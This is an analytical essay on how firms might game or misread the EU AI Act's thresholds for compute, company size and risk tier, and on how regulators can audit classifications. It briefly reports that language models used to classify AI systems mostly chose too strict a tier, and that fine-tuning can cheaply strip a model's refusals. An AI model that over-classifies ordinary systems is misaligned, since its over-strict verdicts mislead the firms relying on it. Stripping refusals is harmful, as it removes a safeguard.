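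Zalando, a German fashion retailer, openly disputed how its users should be counted. It sells its own stock and hosts other sellers, and only the hosting makes it an online platform. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando counted only about 30 million of them, based on the other sellers' share of sales. The Commission used the full figure and designated Zalando a very large platform in April 2023. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which visitors had seen other sellers' listings. Zalando said it would appeal.

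The ruling gives platforms a reason to keep better records, because a company that cannot separate its users has to count all of them. Under Zalando's approach, such a company could have chosen a favourable estimate.

### Thresholds for computing power

The main numerical threshold for AI models is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. If training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ operations, the AI Act presumes that the model is among the most capable and applies further safety duties. The Commission can also put a model below that threshold in this category on other grounds. California's 2025 law on frontier models and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. California reserves its heaviest duties for developers that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

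A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens takes about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold of 10²⁵. With 16 trillion tokens, it takes 9.6 × 10²⁴ and falls just under. The developer could leave out a seventeenth of the data and probably lose very little quality, much as a bank with just over $10 billion in assets loses little by shrinking.

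Compute is also becoming a poorer guide to what a model can do, even when nobody is trying to avoid the rules. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU threshold and roughly a sixth of what the research group Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023, yet V3 outperformed the original GPT-4 on many tests. DeepSeek had good reason to use less compute regardless of the EU's rules, because American export controls limited its supply of chips. The EU's duties for general-purpose models did not yet apply.

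Distillation, in which a developer uses a large model's answers to train a small one, further weakens training compute as a measure of capability. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 reasoning model to train much smaller models, which became far better at mathematics and programming. If a regulator counts only the small model's own training, it misses most of the computing that made the model capable. The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly deal with this by counting the computing used to generate artificial training data. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further by covering a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own computing cost more than $5 million.

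Developers can also shift computing from training to use. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers, and a company can have it try the same problem 100 times and keep the best attempt. This can make the model much more capable at a difficult task without adding to its training total. The same model can therefore pose different risks depending on how much computing its user devotes to each question. A threshold based on capability tests would avoid some of these problems, although developers could then influence their classification by choosing which benchmark results to report.

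### Why regulators use compute anyway

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer has to plan and pay for its chips before training begins, so it can estimate the total early and tell the regulator before the model is on sale. Tests of dangerous capabilities are expensive, and their results depend on how hard the testers try. A compute threshold also exempts nearly everyone. A university group or the company that makes the CV tool cannot use 10²⁵ operations by accident, and neither needs a lawyer to find out that the threshold does not apply to it.

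There are good reasons to use compute as a first filter to pick out a few models for closer examination, but they give less support for treating every model below the threshold as safe. Yew and colleagues cite research that calls the AI Act's compute thresholds a gameable proxy for risk and inadequate for robust governance. That criticism applies most strongly when a regulator relies on compute alone. A threshold used only as a filter still needs updating, because better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year.

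No published case appears to show a developer deliberately keeping a model below a compute threshold to avoid duties. This is only weak evidence that developers do not do so, because they often keep their training compute secret, and a handful of frontier companies, like six banks, is too small a group for economists to detect bunching just below a threshold. A regulator would probably need training records or internal emails to show that a developer had stopped training early because of the law.

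### Modified models and the one-third rule

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model may become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Without a threshold like this, every firm that fine-tuned a model on its own customer emails might have the duties of a model developer.

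A company can make large modifications to a model without becoming a provider. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the company can use just under 10²⁵ to modify it, which is nearly enough to train a new model that crosses the EU threshold. Much smaller changes can also affect safety. A developer can remove a model's refusals to answer dangerous questions using a tiny fraction of the compute that went into training the model.

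A company may not know how much computing the original model took, because its developer keeps the figure secret. If the original is already in the tier with further safety duties, the guidelines then set the limit at a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Any original above the threshold would give a higher limit, so a company gains nothing by not knowing the figure. Both this rule and the Zalando ruling resolve a missing number in the regulator's favour.

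Most companies that adapt a model use far less computing than the one-third threshold, so it does not affect them. It could matter to a well-funded company that takes an open model and trains it heavily for programming or scientific work. The company could stop just below a third without making the product much worse, or present one long modification as two short ones. Only the company would have complete records, and a regulator could not easily work out from the finished model how much computing had been used.

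### Company-size limits under the AI Act

The AI Act also gives relief to smaller companies, which creates size thresholds like those in France. The EU generally defines a small or medium-sized company as one with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. A 2026 amendment extended some of the relief to "small mid-caps", which can have up to 749 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The stated aim was to make it easier for companies to outgrow the smaller category without suddenly facing the rules for large firms.

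Simplified quality management used to be limited to companies with fewer than ten employees, but all small and medium-sized firms can now use it. Hiring a tenth employee no longer raises a company's paperwork costs. The increase now comes with the 250th employee, but far fewer companies are that large, and each can spread the cost over more sales. Raising a threshold can therefore reduce gaming even if costs still jump when a company crosses it.

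The limits on fines create a larger notch. A company with a turnover of €40 million that neglects the high-risk duties faces a maximum fine of €1.2 million (3% of turnover) if it counts as small or medium-sized, but €15 million if it counts as large. If the lower limit also applies to small mid-caps, the jump occurs at larger companies and is proportionally smaller. For a company with a turnover of €140 million, the maximum would rise from €4.2 million to €15 million. Since these are only maximum fines, companies that expect to comply have little reason to care about them, but companies planning to reclassify their systems have more to gain from staying small.

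An AI company can often increase its sales without hiring, but it then reaches the financial limits. Splitting the company in two would not easily avoid them, because the EU's definition normally adds together companies under common control. Companies are more likely to misreport their size. A provider decides for itself whether it is small enough for the simplified procedure, and an authority may not check until something goes wrong. French employers understated their size when a false figure had no consequences for them. The AI Act allows fines for giving authorities misleading information, but a company can use the simplified procedure without reporting its size unless an authority asks.

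### Where threshold gaming is likely

Gaming should be most common where many firms are close to a threshold, shrinking or misreporting is easy, and nobody checks the reported figure. Company-size limits fit this description best and will probably affect more providers than any compute threshold. Each case of gaming will do little harm, though, if it reduces only the firm's paperwork and the system still has to meet the same safety requirements.

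Threshold avoidance is next most likely among companies that heavily modify existing models. Few companies do this, but their computing totals are hard to verify, and they can skip the last few per cent of training with little loss. A developer whose new model would otherwise use just over 10²⁵ operations has a similar incentive, particularly if it has no other model in the tier and would have to set up its safety procedures from scratch.

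Frontier developers are unlikely to hold back their best models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained with over 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold. A developer planning a model with 10²⁶ operations would have to cut that model's training computation by nine-tenths to escape the EU's tier, and would fall behind its rivals. In the banking formula, a bank that stays at a tenth of its preferred size loses two-thirds of its profit. AI companies earn money differently, so the exact share doesn't carry over to them, but their loss would far exceed any plausible saving on compliance. Frontier developers also have to run safety programmes for their existing models, so adding another model costs relatively little.

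Frontier developers have more to gain from disputing which computation counts toward the threshold. They could try to exclude the computation used for abandoned training runs, for generating synthetic data, or for training a larger model that they distilled. They are most likely to do this with their smaller models, which can be near the threshold while inheriting much of the larger model's ability. A regulator trying to catch such cases would learn more by asking how a developer made its small models than by looking for totals just below 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

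## What firms do when the boundary is unclear

A firm can stay just below a threshold only if it knows where the threshold is. Most of the AI Act's boundaries depend on phrases such as "safety component" or "materially influencing", so a provider may not know which side its system is on. It can choose the lighter tier, or it can over-classify the system, treating it as higher-risk than the law requires, to be safe.

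### Why a vague rule can produce too much care

Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*, argued that uncertainty about the law can make people comply more. If a firm does not know how much care a court will demand, each extra bit of care lowers the chance that the court finds it liable, so extra care may be worth the cost even when it does little good. Uncertainty can also make people comply less, as traditional economic models of deterrence implied, because an offender might get away with it.

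Suppose the CV company must take "reasonable" care to test its tool for bias, and must pay for all the harm to applicants if a court decides it did not. The figures are invented and in thousands of euros.

| Spending on tests | Harm to applicants | Chance of liability if testing matters to the court | Company's expected cost | Chance of liability if testing makes no difference | Company's expected cost |
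|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 90 | 90% | 101 | 20% | 38 |
| 40 | 60 | 50% | 70 | 20% | 52 |
| 60 | 50 | 10% | 65 | 20% | 70 |

Spending 40 on testing is best for society, because testing and harm then add up to 100, compared with 110 if the company spends 60. If the company knew that 40 was enough, it would spend exactly that and owe nothing. If it is unsure how much is enough and the court takes testing into account, it spends 60. The last 20 prevents only 10 of harm but cuts the company's expected damages from 30 to 5. If the chance of liability is 20% however much the company tests, perhaps because few applicants ever sue, it spends only 20.

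An earlier working paper, Calfee and Craswell's *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), gives the exact condition. Let x be how risky the firm's conduct is, L(x) the harm it causes, F(x) the chance that the firm is liable, and x* the level of risk that is best for society. The firm is too careful if

F′(x*) L(x*) > [1 − F(x*)] L′(x*)

The left side is the firm's gain from being less likely to pay at all if it acts slightly more safely. The right side is the benefit to others that the firm ignores because it might never have had to pay for the harm. Over-compliance can occur even if courts are too strict as often as they are too lenient. Over-compliance disappears if a firm pays only for the harm beyond what the standard allowed, because a slight breach then costs the firm almost nothing.

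A provider choosing a tier faces a similar problem but has only two options. In the earlier choice model, complying cost 55 and the penalty for wrongly using the lighter tier was 300. A provider that leaves its product unchanged should therefore choose the heavier tier only if it thinks the chance of a penalty is above about 18%. If it thinks its system has a 50% chance of being high-risk and that there is a 10% chance an authority will ever check, it will put the chance of a penalty at 5% and choose the lighter tier.

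So over-classification should be most common among firms that expect scrutiny, such as banks, hospitals and large employers. Small providers that nobody is monitoring are more likely to under-classify. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which firms that may choose how to measure risk pick a method that puts their system in a lighter tier. Their warning is also a prediction.

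### Banks that report too much

Over-caution is easier to observe in banking. American banks must send the government a suspicious-activity report when a payment looks like possible money laundering. They can be fined for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) models the effects of excessive fines.

In the model, a bank sees an imperfect warning sign about a payment and decides whether to report the payment. A short report cannot convey how suspicious the bank is, so the authority knows only whether the bank filed one. The authority then decides how hard to investigate, and fines the bank if it proves laundering that the bank did not report.

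Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 payments are laundering and the warning sign is right 90% of the time. A bank that reports only payments with the sign files 1,080 reports, of which 90 concern real laundering. Each report costs the bank €50, and it expects the authority to discover one in ten unreported cases. With a fine of €100,000, reporting a payment without the sign saves about €11 in expected fines, which is less than the report costs, so the bank does not file one. With a fine of €1 million, it saves about €112, so the bank reports all 10,000 payments. An authority that can investigate 540 reports would find about 45 launderers under the lower fine and about five under the higher one.

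Takáts recommends lower fines for missed reports and a fee for each report filed, so that banks pay for some of the harm they do when excess reports make the useful ones harder to find. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the authority will then investigate harder, which already makes a missed report riskier for the bank.

The American evidence fits the theory but does not prove it. Takáts notes that fines and reports rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons. The number of reports has since grown to about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year, according to FinCEN. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4% of its reports. However, the banks had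 an interest in showing that the work was wasted, and investigators can use a report years later without telling the bank.

Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that pressure from supervisors can produce useful information as well as noise. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, particularly if the authority followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Pressure presumably has this benefit when a bank has been reporting too little.

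AI providers have much less reason to label systems high-risk unnecessarily than banks have to file unnecessary reports. One more report costs a bank little, but one more high-risk system may cost a provider tens of thousands of euros. The transparency tier is a closer parallel to bank reporting, because a company can add "AI may have been used" to everything it publishes at almost no cost. Readers may then learn to ignore the notice, as Takáts says customers do with product warnings.

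### How often the tier is unclear

The best-known early estimate comes from appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business. Its *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) covers 106 systems taken from public descriptions of AI in functions such as marketing, purchasing and human resources. Using a method developed with partner companies, appliedAI assessed whether each system was AI in the legal sense and whether the law covered it, banned it or classed it as high-risk. The law was still under negotiation, so the answers rest on the Commission's 2021 draft and on changes that Parliament and the member states proposed in 2022.

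*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026), the newer study from the appliedAI Institute for Europe, applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups and counted each by its riskiest product.

| | 106 systems (2023) | 628 start-ups (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 19 (18%) | 142 (23%) |
| Not high-risk | 44 (42%) | 417 (66%) |
| Unclear | 42 (40%) | 69 (11%) |
| Possibly banned | 1 (1%) | 0 |

The two studies counted different things in different ways, so the fall from 40% to 11% does not show that the law became clearer. Neither surveyed how firms classify their own systems. The 2023 study assumed that companies would choose the high-risk tier when in doubt, although EU officials thought most unclear cases would end up in the lower tier. Neither study considered the exemption filter, so some of the 142 high-risk start-ups may be exempt.

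The studies are more useful for showing which systems are hard to classify. In 2023, nine of the ten human resources systems were plainly high-risk, while seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. Software that predicts when a machine will need repair was a recurring problem because it was unclear whether it counted as a safety component. In an example from the newer study, a program that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

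The 2026 study also happened to test whether language models over-classify AI systems. Five models, including GPT-4o, voted on each system's tier, and two people then reviewed the result. Among the 559 start-ups that could be placed, the reviewers overruled the models 58 times. In 57 of those cases the models' tier was too strict, including 49 in which they had marked a low-risk start-up as high-risk. Because the reviewers saw the models' answers first, they may have missed other errors, and today's models might do better. But a small firm that asks a chatbot for its tier may well get an over-cautious answer.

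People make mistakes in the same direction. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) had 78 employees of a very large industrial company classify AI systems with an online questionnaire. The researchers watched 11 of them, and when asked about banned practices, several thought about possible misuse of their system instead of its intended purpose, and often chose the wrong tier as a result. Of the 67 who worked alone, 21 had trouble with particular questions. The most common problem they described was working out whether EU product law required an outside assessment, which few engineers can be expected to know. Most providers are much smaller than this company and have no legal department to ask.

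### Guidance that came late

The Commission was already consulting companies about its classification guidelines in July 2025, as the dated response in AFME's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high-risk* (2025) shows, but it missed its February 2026 deadline. It published the draft on 19 May, 75 days before the main high-risk duties were due to begin.

EU negotiators had agreed on 7 May to postpone those duties, but the agreement was not yet law. Parliament voted for it on 16 June, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the member states' final approval on 29 June. For most of the spring, a provider had to plan for August with neither the guidelines nor a guaranteed delay. It could prepare for the heavier tier in case it applied, risk relying on the postponement, or hold its product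 back.

If the Commission adopts the final guidelines at the end of 2026 as planned, the postponement will more than make up for the lost time, giving providers about 11 months to use them instead of the six the Act originally allowed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the EU only bought itself time and left the law's excessive demands in place.

Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, and lawyers already disagree about how broad the draft is. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) says that the Commission resisted pressure to draw the high-risk tier broadly. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that the draft's broad interpretation of the test for regulated products brings in substantially more systems. A company that consults both firms might reasonably choose the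 more cautious reading.

### Paused projects, blanket policies and boilerplate

Evidence that doubt about the boundary has changed companies' behaviour is limited and comes largely from interested parties. AI vendors told appliedAI in 2023 that customers were very reluctant to use a system that might turn out to be high-risk. In July 2026 the German Chamber of Commerce and Industry told the Commission that the high-risk label by itself may discourage companies, especially small ones, from using AI. It gave no figures for abandoned or paused projects.

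Investors do not seem to have been so cautious. In the 2026 start-up study, high-risk companies had raised more money on average than low-risk ones. But the funding data date from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, and a few very large deals dominate the averages.

A company can also save on legal advice by treating every system in a department as high-risk. Judging by the 2023 study, this policy would seldom misclassify systems in human resources but might often do so in accounting. It will appeal most to companies that already have a quality management system and can add another product to it cheaply.

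Putting every system in the heavier tier makes nobody safer if the company then fills in the same template for each one. The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec reviewed American law in fields such as securities and the environment, where companies with internal compliance programmes face less liability. She found growing evidence that these programmes do not deter misconduct and may largely be window-dressing. Templates can also help an inexperienced firm remember what to test, so they are not necessarily a bad sign.

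### When a clearer line helps

Over-classification does some good if providers actually take the extra care. The CV database from the earlier example is exempt, but a provider that tested it anyway might discover that it fails to recognise foreign nursing degrees. But over-classification also leaves inspectors less time for dangerous systems. If 40 of every 100 systems registered as high-risk do not belong there, an authority that picks systems at random wastes two-fifths of its inspections. Providers also drop some harmless products because they wrongly believe they must pay to comply with the heavier tier.

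Clearer rules reduce these costs but can make avoidance easier. American banks must report every cash transaction above $10,000, and launderers responded by splitting their cash into smaller deposits. The government added the suspicious-activity report in 1996 and, according to Takáts, left "suspicious" vague so that criminals could not plan around it. That vagueness also made banks unsure what to report. The two duties work better together, since a series of deposits just under $10,000 is suspicious.

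For AI, a clear line is safest when a provider cannot cross it without changing the risk. Whether the software scores individual applicants is a good test, because removing the score changes what recruiters receive. A line based on a product's label, or on whether a person signs off on the result, is just as clear but much easier to get around.

The German Chamber wants templates and sample wording for describing a system's purpose, and wants fines only for deliberate misrepresentation. Both would reassure an honest small firm. But sample wording would also give a dishonest firm a description to copy, and to fine it the authority would have to prove that the firm knew the description was false. A milder penalty for honest mistakes near the boundary would provide much of the same reassurance while still penalizing careless providers.

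Companies may even accept a stricter rule if it is clear. Baker and Raskolnikov (2017), in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, show that uncertainty harms firms most when regulators concentrate on the worst offenders, and note that large, well-advised companies lobby for clarity even when it means less favourable rules. The Commission could therefore draw some boundaries clearly but slightly too wide. That would suit a bank with a compliance department better than a start-up with one product, which would have to pay for compliance that a narrower boundary would not require.

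## Checking that firms classify their systems correctly

A clear boundary between risk tiers does little good if a provider can misclassify its system without being noticed. Authorities need ways to find wrong classifications and make them unprofitable. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, so the evidence on what works comes mainly from competition law and pollution control.

### Testing what a system does

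An inspector who doubts a firm's classification can test the product. For a "CV organiser", she could open an account, upload 20 invented CVs and see whether the software scores or ranks them. EU law on product inspections lets authorities buy samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. A simple check would probably take a few days and cost little more than a subscription.

Turning the result into a legal finding is harder. The text marked up by Osborne Clarke defines intended purpose by the provider's documents and marketing, and the definition does not mention what the system does. An inspector who finds a ranking function therefore has to connect it to something the provider wrote. That should be easy if the product has a button marked "rank applicants", but not if it is a general chatbot that ranks CVs when somebody asks.

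Other parts of the Act already cover uses beyond the provider's stated purpose. In 2026, the European Union amended the Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, even if the provider never intended that use. The ban applies if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Legislators could write a similar test for hiring tools, but almost any chatbot can rank CVs, so almost every chatbot provider would have to block such requests or meet the high-risk duties.

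A product can also behave differently during a test than in normal use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory conditions and cut emissions only during tests. Measurements on the road helped expose it. An AI provider could give inspectors a tool with its ranking function switched off, then turn the function on for paying customers. Inspectors should therefore sometimes examine the version a customer is using.

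### Anti-circumvention clauses

Legislators cannot foresee every way of dividing or redesigning a product to avoid regulation, but a general clause against circumvention lets an authority act against methods that no specific rule mentions. Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act is a model for such a clause. It forbids a platform company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to stay below the size thresholds. If a company does so, the Commission can still apply the law to it. The article also bars companies already covered from undermining their duties through contracts, technology or interface design.

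An AI version could require authorities to classify a system by its combined function if the provider has split, renamed or restaffed it without reducing the risk to the people it affects. The CV company would then gain nothing by selling its ranking tool as three modules, and a developer could not escape its duties by presenting one long modification of a model as two short ones. The clause needs the condition about risk because without it the clause could apply to a company that removed the ranking to leave the high-risk tier, which is a change the law should encourage.

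An anti-circumvention clause like Article 13 of the EU's Digital Markets Act is easy to write, but litigating it is expensive. In a tiered AI law, such a clause would also make the boundary between tiers less certain, so careful firms may place their systems in a higher tier than the rules require. There is little evidence on whether Article 13 deters circumvention. The European Commission's first fines under the Act, €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in April 2025, were for breaches of its ordinary duties, not of Article 13.

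### Several criteria and a right to rebut

A firm has less reason to stay just below a threshold if the authority can also consider other facts. The Digital Markets Act presumes that a platform company is a "gatekeeper", and so has extra duties, if it passes thresholds for its finances and number of users. The company can present evidence that it is not a gatekeeper, and the Commission can designate a company as one even if it falls below the thresholds.

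In 2023 the European Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's browser should stay outside the Digital Markets Act although they met its thresholds. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, argued that it was a challenger to the established platforms, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in July 2024. In April 2024 the Commission designated Apple's iPad operating system even though it had too few users to meet the threshold. These cases show that an authority can correct a numerical test in both directions, but they don't show that companies stopped managing their user numbers to stay below the thresholds.

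The AI Act has a similar arrangement for general-purpose models. A developer that uses more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model can argue that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk, based on factors such as its size, training data, benchmark results, and number of users. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations therefore cannot be sure of avoiding the extra duties.

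This method suits a few dozen models better than thousands of CV tools, because officials have to study each case. The exemption filter for high-risk systems is similar but takes officials less work. The law presumes that a listed system is high-risk, and the provider may rebut that presumption, but the provider also decides whether its own rebuttal succeeds.

### Letting someone else choose the tier

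An authority, rather than the provider, could judge whether a system listed as high-risk actually poses little risk. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers claiming their listed system posed no significant risk should first notify a national authority, which would have three months to object. The final law replaced this with self-assessment and a public register.

Even honest providers can misclassify their systems. *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, describes people who worked with the same system and disagreed about whether it was high-risk. One person thought a system was not high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had already dealt with the risks. Neither is a ground for exemption under the Act. The agency conducted 38 interviews in five countries, according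 to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*, and finished them before the Commission had drafted its guidelines. The interviews show that people can misunderstand the rules, but not how often providers will misclassify systems once they have guidance.

Prior approval would catch some of these mistakes, but it would also delay honest providers. It would not guarantee accuracy either. German supervisors had to approve banks' risk models before use, and the models still understated how many borrowers would default.

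Private assessors could take on some of the authorities' work. But a provider that chooses and pays its assessor can switch to another if it dislikes the answer, which gives assessors a reason to be lenient.

### Independent auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict of interest comes from Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. A bad report can lead to fines or closure. But plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000–15,000 rupees (about $200–300), often less than it cost to take the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and seldom used them.

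Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on all 473 plants of one audited class in two industrial regions. They chose about half at random, and 3ie, a body that funds evaluations of development programmes, gives the number as 233. The new system changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
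- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technical agencies made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

The other plants kept hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers repeated some readings at those plants too, without using the results to reward or punish anyone. There, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution limit, and many of the false figures were just below that limit.

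Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report such false compliance, a fall of 23 percentage points. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from hiring more honest people. In a survey about six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the other plants. The dirtiest plants improved most, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

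Independent checking can therefore change what firms do as well as what auditors write. But Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. Other comparisons in their data suggest that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself. A legislature that copied only the random assignment, without the higher fees and back-checks, might see a much smaller effect.

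Back-checks are less reliable for classification than for measuring smoke. In Gujarat, a back-check produced a pollution reading that the auditor should have found too. But two competent lawyers may disagree about whether a task is "preparatory", so a second opinion on a borderline system shows whether assessors agree more than whether the classification is correct. Back-checks would work better on facts, such as whether the software scores individuals. Authorities could also give assessors test cases whose correct tier is already settled.

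### The dispute over the register

Publishing claims of exemption is much cheaper than having an outsider assess each one. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed that providers claiming the exemption should no longer have to register their systems in the EU's public database.

The European Commission argued that requiring companies to register exempt systems was an unjustified burden because these systems do not pose a significant risk. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that registering would take a company two and a half hours and cost €100. At most 1,485 companies would have to register, so dropping the requirement would save up to €148,500 a year. That is at most 0.05% of the €300–430 million or so that the whole package of AI amendments was expected to save. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, welcomed the proposal as relief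 for "a vast number of businesses", which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's estimate of how many would have to register.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected in January 2026. In the *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they said that deleting the duty would encourage providers to claim the exemption "without critical analysis". Customers would lose a way to check a product before buying it, and authorities would lose an early warning. Providers would still have to keep a written assessment, but an authority that had never heard of the system would not know to ask for it.

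The Commission's argument holds only if the provider has classified its system correctly, and the register helps others check that. A system that only sorts forms deserves light treatment, but the authority has to know the system exists before it can tell whether it is a form sorter or a disguised ranking tool. The case for keeping the register was strong, given that the cost was only €100.

Parliament and the member states agreed on a compromise on 7 May 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal* reported that providers would again have to register. The European Union kept the registration requirement in the final law, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the form.

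| Information about an exempt system | Original Act | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, product name and intended purpose | Public | Public |
| Which exemption condition the provider relies on | Public | Public |
| Short summary of the reasons | Public | Not in the register |
| Countries where the system is available | Public | Not in the register |
| Full written assessment | Authorities can request it | Authorities can request it |

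Without the summary, weak claims are harder to spot, because an entry reading "preparatory task" looks the same whether the provider has a careful argument or none. The register also no longer lists the countries where a tool is sold, so an inspector in Lisbon can't tell from the register whether a Finnish provider sells its tool in Portugal.

FRA notes that only the Commission and certain national authorities will see entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control. Providers in those fields do not have to state which condition they rely on, although a wrong exemption there can affect somebody's liberty or right to asylum.

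The register will also omit any system that its provider claims is outside the high-risk list altogether, such as a ranking tool that the company describes as an office organiser. The Act's EU-wide list of fines does not include failing to register an exemption, so the penalty for that depends on national law.

The entries could still help improve the filter over time. Under Article 6, the Commission must delete an exemption condition if concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the law's level of protection. If inspectors checked 50 systems registered as "preparatory" and found that 30 ranked people, that would be good evidence for changing the condition. Such a sample would be hard to draw without a register.

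### How many audits would be enough

In the choice model, complying becomes cheaper than reclassifying once r + qS exceeds K + l. With the figures from the worked example, in thousands of euros, the two are equal when

10 + 300q = 55, so q = 45/300 = 15%.

The 15% is the yearly chance that a firm with a wrong classification is caught and fined. If inspectors recognised only three of every four wrong classifications, they would have to audit 20% of systems a year to reach that 15%.

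The required rate also depends heavily on the size of the fine, and the Act caps fines at lower amounts for smaller companies. The next table keeps the other costs the same and assumes that the authority always imposes the maximum fine.

| Company's turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of a fine needed |
|---|---|---|
| €10 million | €300,000 | 15% |
| €4 million | €120,000 | 37.5% |
| €2 million | €60,000 | 75% |
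| €1 million | €30,000 | Even certainty is not enough |
| Too large for the lower limits | At least €15 million | At most 0.3% |

A very low audit rate can therefore deter large companies, while fines alone can hardly deter the smallest. A company that is caught also has to change its product or comply, and it may lose customers. These consequences lower the audit rate needed, but actual fines are likely to be below the maximum, which raises it.

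Under Article 80 of the AI Act, if an authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly claimed an exemption, it evaluates the system and can order the provider to comply by a deadline. It can impose a fine if the provider misses the deadline or misclassified the system "to circumvent" the high-risk requirements. Authorities may also use the register to carry out checks, which would allow them to select systems at random.

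Having to prove a motive weakens enforcement. A provider with a plausible written assessment can say it made an honest mistake, correct the classification on time and probably avoid a fine. It will still have postponed the cost of compliance until an authority checked. If providers expect this treatment, S is close to zero for a first offence, and even frequent audits will not make complying the cheaper choice. An authority might argue that the provider also breached its ordinary high-risk duties, but no court has yet ruled on that.

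One remedy would be to charge any provider that misclassifies a system the compliance costs it saved, and to keep the larger fine for deliberate cases. An honest provider would end up no better or worse off than if it had complied from the start, and a dishonest one could no longer keep the savings from a borderline argument that was later rejected.

### Whether authorities have the staff

The European Commission estimates that 1,485 companies use the filter. Auditing 15% of them each year would mean roughly 223 audits across the EU, or about eight per country. If each audit took five working days, four or five full-time inspectors could do them all. Their time would cost about €270,000 a year at the €30 an hour that the Commission assumes for national officials.

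This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out companies with fewer than ten employees, which include many AI start-ups, and counts companies rather than systems. It also assumes that a third of firms using AI also develop it, that 10% of those make systems on the high-risk list, and that at most 20% of these could be exempt. But even five times as many audits would need only about 22 inspectors, so auditing 15% of registered exemptions looks feasible.

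Finding misclassified systems outside the register would take far more people. By the same assumptions, nearly 67,000 companies develop AI that is not on the high-risk list. Auditing 15% of them each year would require about 10,000 audits and some 200 inspectors, and most audits would only confirm that systems such as spam filters had been classified correctly. Authorities would do better to search the fields where firms benefit from describing their systems falsely. In recruitment, for example, they could list the products on sale, remove those registered as high-risk or exempt, and test a sample of the rest.

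Language models could help with the first pass through the advertising. In the appliedAI Institute's study of German start-ups, when models erred, they nearly always chose too strict a tier. That bias does little harm if the models only pick out products for a person to examine.

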